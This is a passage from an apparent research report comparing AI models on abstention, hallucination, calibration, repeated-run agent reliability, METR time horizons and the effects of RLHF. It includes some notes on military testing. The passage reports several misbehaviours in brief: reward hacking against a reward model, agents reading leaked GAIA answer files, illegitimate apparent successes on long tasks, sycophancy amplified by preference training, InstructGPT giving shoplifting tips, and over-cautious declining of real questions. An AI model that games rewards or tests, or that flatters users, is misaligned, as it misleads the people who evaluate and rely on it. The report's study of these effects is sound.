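| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, which would appear to impose an alignment tax even though the model had lost no knowledge.

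A model's accuracy depends partly on how often it guesses rather than declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when it was told that declining would earn nothing. A capabilities score built from such tests will therefore underrate a model that declines often, much as counting refusals as failures underrated Fable 5.

The experiment is also a recent test of overconfidence. A calibrated model that followed the stated rule would have an expected score of at least zero, because it would answer only when doing so raised its expected score. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were either overconfident or bad at applying the rule, and both faults have the same effect on users.

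### Accuracy and hallucination in AA-Omniscience

The largest comparison of what models know with how often they guess comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions to 36 models, on subjects from law and medicine to software. The models had no search tools, and the instructions said that declining was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then graded each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main measures are

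index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and depends partly on accuracy, since every correct answer raises it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A model that declined every question would score zero on both, and its index would have ranked it fourth of the 36.

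GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, had an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent.

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,340 | 960 |
| Incorrect | 2,965 | 1,310 |
| Partly correct or declined | 695 | 3,730 |
| Index | −10 | −6 |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Haiku, and more than twice as many wrong ones. Leaving aside partly correct answers, GPT-5 was right in 44 per cent of the cases it answered and Haiku in 42 per cent, so an answer from Haiku was no more reliable. Haiku's advantage therefore comes from answering less often.

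Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a declined question earns zero, GPT-5 scores about 39 − 49.4L per hundred questions and Haiku about 16 − 21.8L. Haiku scores higher once L is above 0.83. But GPT-5's score falls below zero at 0.79 and Haiku's at 0.73, so on these figures, a model that declined every question would beat both whenever Haiku beats GPT-5. These questions were unusually hard, and the result may not hold for easier ones.

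Only three models scored above zero on the AA-Omniscience index. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36 per cent. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's score on a broad capability index did not reliably predict its score on AA-Omniscience. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on general capability but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed often, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, did well on AA-Omniscience.

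Models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the highest index is now 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but an index of 46. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions incorrectly, which is a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11 per cent, which together with its index implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong.

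Unlike GPT-5 and Haiku, these two models differ in how reliable their answers are. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 93 per cent of Gemini 4 Carbon's were right, compared with 76 per cent of Fable 5.1's. Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable, but the reduction in wrong answers was much larger. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 4 per cent, but it is not among the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't be much above 48 per cent. Among the leading models of late 2026, the most accurate is still not the one that guesses least.

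### Size and the willingness to answer

Larger models have often been less likely to decline to answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that early language models often avoided questions, whereas larger, more fine-tuned models more often gave plausible wrong answers. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but users could not count on correct answers at any level of difficulty.

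Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested abstention with concepts that do not exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names to invent concepts such as "levamisole dermatitis", checked that each was absent from a huge collection of text, and asked models what it meant, when it originated and so on. Any answer that accepts the concept as real counts as a hallucination. The table gives the average hallucination rate over eight sets of questions for models from two families.

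| Model | Weights, billions | Average hallucination rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 | 21 |
| | 4 | 13 |
| | 8 | 9 |
| | 14 | 7 |
| | 32 | 18 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 8 |
| | 70 | 22 |

In the Qwen family, abstention improved with size up to 14 billion weights and then got much worse. Jung and Gonen do not establish why. OpenAI's article suggests that recognising its limits may be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one that has learned a little must estimate whether its answer is likely to be correct. This might explain why the largest models guess more, but not why the smallest Qwen model did so badly.

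Reasoning models also tended to hallucinate more than other models on these questions, and Jung and Gonen cite earlier work in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Such training would raise a model's capability while making it less reliable in this respect. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the effect, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort.

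A high abstention rate can also be a sign of too much caution. The models that most often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones. Declining did not always prevent mistakes, since 11 of the 64 such responses that Jung and Gonen read closely contained false or invented statements about related subjects.

### Whether knowing when to stop is a capability

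Abstention by itself adds no correct answers, and in the SimpleQA experiment it removed some. So a method that only makes a model decline more often does not increase its general capability, defined as performance across tasks. But it may still help people get much more done with the model.

Suppose the army's classifier labels 1,000 photographs and gets 800 right, and an analyst has time to check and correct the 250 least confident labels. If the classifier's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, those 250 will include about 50 of the 200 errors, and correcting them will raise accuracy to about 85 per cent. If they include all 200 errors, accuracy will reach 100 per cent. Better discrimination can therefore improve the accuracy of the whole system without changing the classifier's labels or the number of photographs the analyst checks. With two possible labels, temperature scaling would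 make no difference, because the same 250 labels would still be the least confident.

Discrimination can also improve the model's own answers. If a model is right half the time and makes two independent attempts at each question, at least one will be right 75 per cent of the time. A model that always recognises the better attempt will therefore score 75 per cent, compared with 50 if it picks at random. Kalai and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. When there was no reward for declining, they had each model choose the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points, though this required extra computation. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at this kind of self-assessment. A method that improves discrimination is therefore much less likely than temperature scaling to be capability-neutral.

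Even when a system can abstain, accuracy may matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two versions of one image classifier. The larger version's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its calibration error was 0.9 points higher. The researchers assigned a fixed penalty to each abstention and a larger one to each mistake. The more accurate version had the lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70 per cent. A rival choosing between better calibration and better accuracy would usually have reason to choose accuracy.

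A state would give away almost nothing by sharing temperature scaling, which has been public since 2017 and takes a few lines of code. A rival's army is more likely to lack labelled data from the conditions in which it would fight, but those data could also train a more accurate classifier. A scoring rule is safer to share, because the rival's engineers would still have to build a system that scores well under it. For example, a government could advise a rival to test its warning systems with a penalty of 99 points for each false alarm, which favours systems that raise an alarm only when it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right. The rule must also penalize a system for declining to judge whether missiles are on their way, because a commander would then have to decide without its help in the few minutes that remain.

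## Repeated trials of AI agents

An AI agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, but a single accuracy score doesn't show this inconsistency. Researchers measure it by giving the agent each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues applied their twelve reliability metrics to such repeated runs and found that newer agents were better calibrated and much more accurate than those of 2024, but only slightly more consistent from run to run.

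### How the study worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). All three developers have since released stronger models. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and people typically answer more than 90 per cent of them correctly. The study used 165 of the questions. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated airline customer. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

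Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They made tool calls fail at random, for example by timing out. They also changed the format of data and tools, so a departure time of 14:00 might appear as 2:00 PM. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for rule violations.

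| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives rewording, tool faults and new formats |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

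### What the consistency score rewards

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.64, because consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, while a task with a rate of 0.5 scores 0. When a task is run five times, one result that differs from the other four lowers its score from 1 to 0.36.

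The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The final version corrects this mistake, so the preprint's range of 30 to 75 per cent is out of date. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 55 to 87 per cent.

Using only five runs also slightly overstates the consistency of an inconsistent agent. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its expected score over K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average over five runs instead of 0.

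### Findings by dimension

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists every agent's scores. The rank correlations below are calculated from these scores and accuracy on the same tasks. With 15 agents, unrelated scores would produce a correlation above about 0.52 or below about -0.52 one time in twenty.

| Score | GAIA | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
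| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Rule compliance | – | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Discrimination | −0.21 | 0.42 |

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination has not improved as much on GAIA. The most accurate agent there got 79 per cent of the tasks right but had the lowest discrimination, at 0.57 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Its confidence was fairly close to its overall success rate but barely distinguished the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's replies may help an agent tell whether it has completed the task.

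Recent models also break fewer rules. Compliance, the share of tasks without a violation, averages 0.67 for the least accurate agent and 0.99 for the most accurate. This partly reflects competence, because the most common violation of the τ-bench rules was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that calculates better makes this mistake less often even if it is no more inclined to follow rules. The table leaves out GAIA compliance because every agent scored at least 0.98.

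Run-to-run consistency has improved little. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to do a task and doesn't always choose the same one. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.2 are typical of the pattern on τ-bench, according to their Princeton scores:

| τ-bench score | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
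|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rule compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton.

Rewording still lowers accuracy on GAIA, where agents kept between 66 and 100 per cent of their original accuracy. The agent that kept all of it had started at only 34 per cent. Rewording usually had less effect on τ-bench, where an agent has few valid actions to choose from and a small misunderstanding is less likely to lead it to a wrong one. Some rewordings may also have changed the task. One of the study's examples, written in a looser style than the main results use, changes a traveller's three checked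 bags to "a few bags with me".

Most agents coped well with tool faults and new formats, but the fault test was mild. The test program injected faults into 20 per cent of tool calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30 per cent chance of recovery on the first retry, 50 on the second and 70 on the third. These retries resolved about 90 per cent of the faults before they reached the agent, so only about 2 per cent of all calls still failed. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent could work through a serious breakdown.

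### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. But a property can improve slowly and still track capability closely, and across these models overall reliability has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. Part of that correlation is built in, because overall reliability includes a predictability score based on the Brier score, which itself incorporates accuracy. Averaging only consistency and robustness lowers the correlation to about 0.65.

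The pace is also hard to judge because the two scales differ. Between the least and most accurate agents, accuracy rises from 17 to 80 per cent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. The reliability gain is smaller in absolute terms, but it closes about half the gap to a perfect score, compared with three-quarters for accuracy. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would make agents perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

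The low correlation for outcome consistency on GAIA needs a correction too. An agent with average accuracy A can't score below (2A − 1)². The least accurate agent, at 12.9 per cent, is therefore guaranteed at least 0.55, while an agent at 50 per cent could score 0. In Princeton's GAIA results, that weakest agent ties for the best outcome consistency, at 0.84, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.60. To remove the effect, compare an agent's inconsistency with the most that its accuracy allows:

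adjusted consistency = 1 − (1 − C) / (4A(1 − A))

Here C is outcome consistency. The weakest agent's score drops to 0.64 and the most accurate agent's to 0.76. The correlation between consistency and accuracy rises from 0.30 to about 0.5. This is still weaker than the correlation between calibration and accuracy, but it no longer suggests that consistency is independent of accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues' comparison may understate how much consistency has improved in newer models, because of the temperature settings. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which makes a model choose its most probable next word every time. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load. Reasoning models, which are more common among the newer releases, don't offer this setting and ran with their usual randomness.

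The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, one of which has only 26 tasks. Each benchmark was run with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might change the ranking. An audit found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers or look them up in online copies of the benchmark. The final results come from a version that blocks both.

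Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so a user who cares mainly about repeatable results could weight it more heavily and rank the agents differently. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, says that correlated metrics may count the same property twice and that the safety scores depend on an AI judge of unknown reliability. Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they did not pick the metrics to produce a slow trend.

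Rabanser and colleagues think it likely that developers trained directly for calibration and rule-following, although they cannot confirm this because the training is secret. If they are right, the high correlations for these two scores partly reflect what developers chose to work on. Consistency could also improve quickly once developers make it a target.

### Other repeated-run studies

No full replication of the study has appeared, but other work from 2026 also finds large differences between identical runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), one mid-range coding agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its outcome consistency was therefore between 0.52 and 0.68, close to GPT-5.5's on GAIA. Yet its overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

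An agent's average score can stay nearly the same from run to run while its results on individual tasks change, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several agents. The share of tasks whose result varied between runs ranged from 18 per cent for GPT-Sol to 46 per cent for Sonnet, but no model's average score changed by more than about 0.03. On a larger set of tasks, 78 per cent of the variation in Sonnet's scores came from differences between tasks and 22 per cent from differences between runs of the same task, which someone who saw only one run would mistake for a stable property of the agent.

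Small improvements in an agent's score are hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points took about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point took about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, as it does in most statistical tests.

Agents that act more consistently also tend to be right more often. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on 19 tasks, with 1,140 runs in total. When the choice and order of tools varied little between runs, 90.2 per cent of results were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent when they varied a lot. Differences in task difficulty could explain this link, since an agent is likely to do an easy task correctly and in the same way each time. Even so, testers who don't know the right answers can look for variation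 in tool use to find tasks the agent may be getting wrong.

### Task length at 50 and 80 per cent success

Researchers also study reliability by measuring how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take on software tasks and runs each agent six times per task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent. In its first paper on time horizons (2025), METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at around 50 minutes.

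A year later the horizons were much longer, but the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent figures had not closed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) put the 50 per cent horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Both estimates are rough, ranging from 5 to 61 hours for the first and from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the second. Across the models that Metavert compares, the 80 per cent horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50 per cent one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar.

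Both horizons come from one fitted curve. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t the length of a task, then

P(success) = σ(β · ln(h/t))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The ratio between the horizons depends only on β, and a constant ratio means that β has stayed about the same while h has grown. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has to estimate this slope as well as the horizon.

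This evidence supports the view that reliability on a fixed task rises with capability. At a ratio of eight, a task that models complete half the time becomes one they complete 80 per cent of the time after the 50 per cent horizon doubles three times. Higher standards remain far off, though. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent success shrinks the 12-hour horizon to about 44 seconds. That figure only illustrates how much harder the 99 per cent standard is to meet. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

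An agent with a 50 per cent success rate may have much better odds on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was therefore at least two-thirds.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

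### What a military tester needs

Suppose an army tests two agents that turn intelligence reports into supply orders. Both get 60 per cent of the orders right, but agent A always succeeds on the same 60 per cent, while agent B has a 60 per cent chance on each order. Developers often report the chance that at least one of five attempts at an order succeeds, which averages 60 per cent for A and 99 per cent for B. The army needs to know the chance that all five succeed, which averages 60 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B. A's failures are easier to plan around, but an enemy who discovers one can exploit it repeatedly.

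Five successes in five runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a failure. For 99.9 per cent, the tester needs 2,995. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think autonomous agents in high-stakes work need between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

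Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate too low to demonstrate by repeated testing. Its standards also require deterministic software and an analysis of how each system can fail. Nobody can yet do that analysis in full for an agent built on a language model, because its failures haven't been fully catalogued and its range of tasks is open-ended. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want the required reliability to rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one order in ten may still help an officer who checks every order, but it shouldn't send orders without that check.

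A military tester could copy the method in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). It keeps the metrics separate, so an agent can't make up for broken rules with good calibration. Testers also set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so nobody can lower the standard after seeing the scores.

Some capability-neutral methods make an agent more consistent without changing its expected accuracy. For example, if engineers remove every source of randomness, the agent does the same thing whenever it gets exactly the same input, so its outcome consistency is 1. But the improvement may be superficial, because a small change in the input's wording could still turn success into failure. A tester should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat the runs.

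Taking the majority answer of three independent runs raises a success rate of 80 per cent on a task to about 90, and lowers a rate of 20 per cent to about 10. On an equal mix of such tasks, consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.63 while accuracy stays at 50 per cent. If the agent is right 80 per cent of the time on every task, accuracy rises by almost 10 percentage points. The same method can therefore raise a strong agent's accuracy while leaving a weak agent's unchanged.

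## Before-and-after experiments with preference-based fine-tuning

Preference-based fine-tuning is the clearest case of a safety method that also made AI systems more useful. It doesn't always raise benchmark scores, and it can make a model worse calibrated, more sycophantic and better at getting people to accept wrong answers. Researchers still disagree about how much it sped up AI development.

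### How the training works

A pre-trained language model continues a text in a plausible way, which is not always what its user wants. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, produced more story prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to follow instructions instead. They called the result InstructGPT and made versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. Their RLHF procedure has four steps:

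1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers train the model to imitate these demonstrations. InstructGPT's covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors compare the model's answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Four answers give six pairs to learn from, and nine give 36.
3. The researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer in a pair people prefer.
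4. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. For each pair, its training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

The S-shaped function σ gives the predicted probability that a person will choose the preferred answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the prediction is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. Contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons, which limits how accurate the predictions can be.

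Without some limit, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw signs of this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two to train the language model. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training began to score the language model's answers higher than the other reward model did.

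The last step therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the model that the demonstrations produced:

reward = r(answer) − β · log(probability under the new model / probability under the earlier model)

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. An answer that has become 100 times as probable then loses 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with β at 2, a setting that barely let the model change. For the largest InstructGPT, training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning together used less than 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

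### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85 per cent of comparisons. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

Truthfulness improved too. On tasks such as summarising a given text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25 to 69 per cent for the largest model. When the prompt included an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, that share rose only from 24 to 32 per cent, because InstructGPT often gave true but uninformative answers.

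The effect on toxicity depended on the instructions. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when asked to be offensive it was more toxic. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 listed unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave tips. GPT-3's answer was harmless only because it didn't follow the request. Some benchmarks similarly score agents as safe when they fail at the task. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritised helpfulness in the training. They found no significant reduction in social bias.

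### The alignment tax and its partial repair

The training lowered several benchmark scores. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-weight models, with no worked examples in the prompt. For the last column, the researchers mixed ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning so that the model continued training on text prediction.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pre-training text |
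|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that require reasoning over a passage | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completion | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, whether a conclusion follows from a passage | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The added text recovered nearly 80 per cent of the lost performance on SQuAD and about 70 per cent on translation, but only 15 per cent on DROP. On HellaSwag it raised the model's score above GPT-3's. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty a hundred times the usual size did not restore the lost scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

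A model trained only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, scored 15.8 on DROP, so imitation alone can account for most of the loss on that benchmark. Much of the loss also disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, with GPT-3 scoring 35.3 and the repaired InstructGPT 33.3. This suggests that InstructGPT kept most of the ability but became less likely to use it without examples.

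Ouyang and colleagues wanted to reduce the performance loss from RLHF because it gives developers a reason to use models without the safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who also found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, worked best of the remedies they tried.

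### Larger models and the alignment bonus

In an earlier Anthropic study, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a milder method. They wrote a prompt that made a model more helpful, honest and harmless, then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. According to *[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the models lost a little accuracy on Lambada, a word-prediction test, and the loss was about the same at every model size.

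Bai and colleagues then tried full RLHF on models of different sizes, using separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Small models scored much lower after RLHF, a drop known as an alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights showed an alignment bonus, scoring higher than before when the prompt had no worked examples and about the same when it had some. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the exception among the seven. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models already trained on code.

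Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less when they learn something new, and warn that experiments on small models alone could mislead researchers about large ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT lost accuracy on HellaSwag before the repair and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model did not. The two teams also used different data and training steps, and Bai and colleagues' average left out translation, SQuAD and DROP, where InstructGPT's scores fell most.

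The choice of preferences also affects safety. Models that Bai and colleagues trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful answers. Reward models trained mainly on comparisons of either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, because the two goals can conflict. The most helpful reply to a request for help robbing a bank, for example, is also the most harmful. Training on both kinds of comparison produced models that were helpful and much less harmful, and larger reward models handled the combination better.

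### What "more useful" means

People might prefer a tuned model because it has new abilities, because it makes existing abilities easier to use, or because its answers appeal to them more.

There is little evidence that RLHF added much new ability to these models. GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent on the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after, according to 1cademy's *Origin of GPT-4 Exam Capabilities in Pre-training*, a page of course notes. Better instruction-following helps little on multiple-choice exams, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains on other tasks. Bai and colleagues think better instruction-following is the more likely cause of the programming gains in their experiment, though the gains could reflect new skill.

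There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning makes existing abilities easier to access. RLHF improved Bai and colleagues' large models only when the prompt lacked worked examples, which suggests that RLHF and worked examples have much the same effect. Similarly, InstructGPT won 85 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3, but only 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good instruction-following. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in languages other than English. Its fine-tuning data included little of either, so most of those abilities probably came from pre-training. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting.

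Making a model's existing abilities easier to use still improves its performance. Someone who gets a correct translation on the first attempt has a more useful system, even if the original model could have produced it with a better prompt. RLHF therefore increases capability in such cases, without necessarily adding knowledge. Engineers who already write good prompts gain less from it.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena score models by preference, and both correlate with general capability. But people can also prefer an answer for its tone, length or apparent authority, so an experiment has to measure correctness separately to distinguish ability from appeal.

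### Loss of calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training made GPT-4 more factual and better at behaving as intended. Post-training also damaged its calibration. According to 1cademy's *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment*, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to MMLU answers closely matched how often those answers were right before post-training, but matched much less well afterwards. Its average exam score hardly changed, so the training affected GPT-4's confidence far more than its accuracy.

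The difference between the two kinds of training explains why this can happen. Pre-training scores a model on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. That is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that people like. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

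old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions, each time giving one answer a probability of 60 per cent and the other 40 per cent, and the more likely answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Because people tend to prefer the more likely answer, the reward model scores it higher by 2β. Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of that answer by e², from 1.5 to about 11. This raises its probability to 92 per cent, although it is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

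*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this account with three versions of one 7-billion-weight model. The pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations were better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation and was significantly miscalibrated. This method trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The results are more informative than a comparison between different companies' models because all three versions share the same pre-training, but they cover only one model family.

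Fine-tuning doesn't always damage calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that combine images with language and found that, after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more data sets than it worsened on. It compared models before and after fine-tuning in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning.

Developers can also try to restore calibration after fine-tuning. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the pre-trained model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing its weights. It also warns that better confidence figures may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

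### Agreement with false beliefs

Preference training can also make a model more likely to agree with a user who is mistaken. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the same ideal trade-off between reward and drift gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers)

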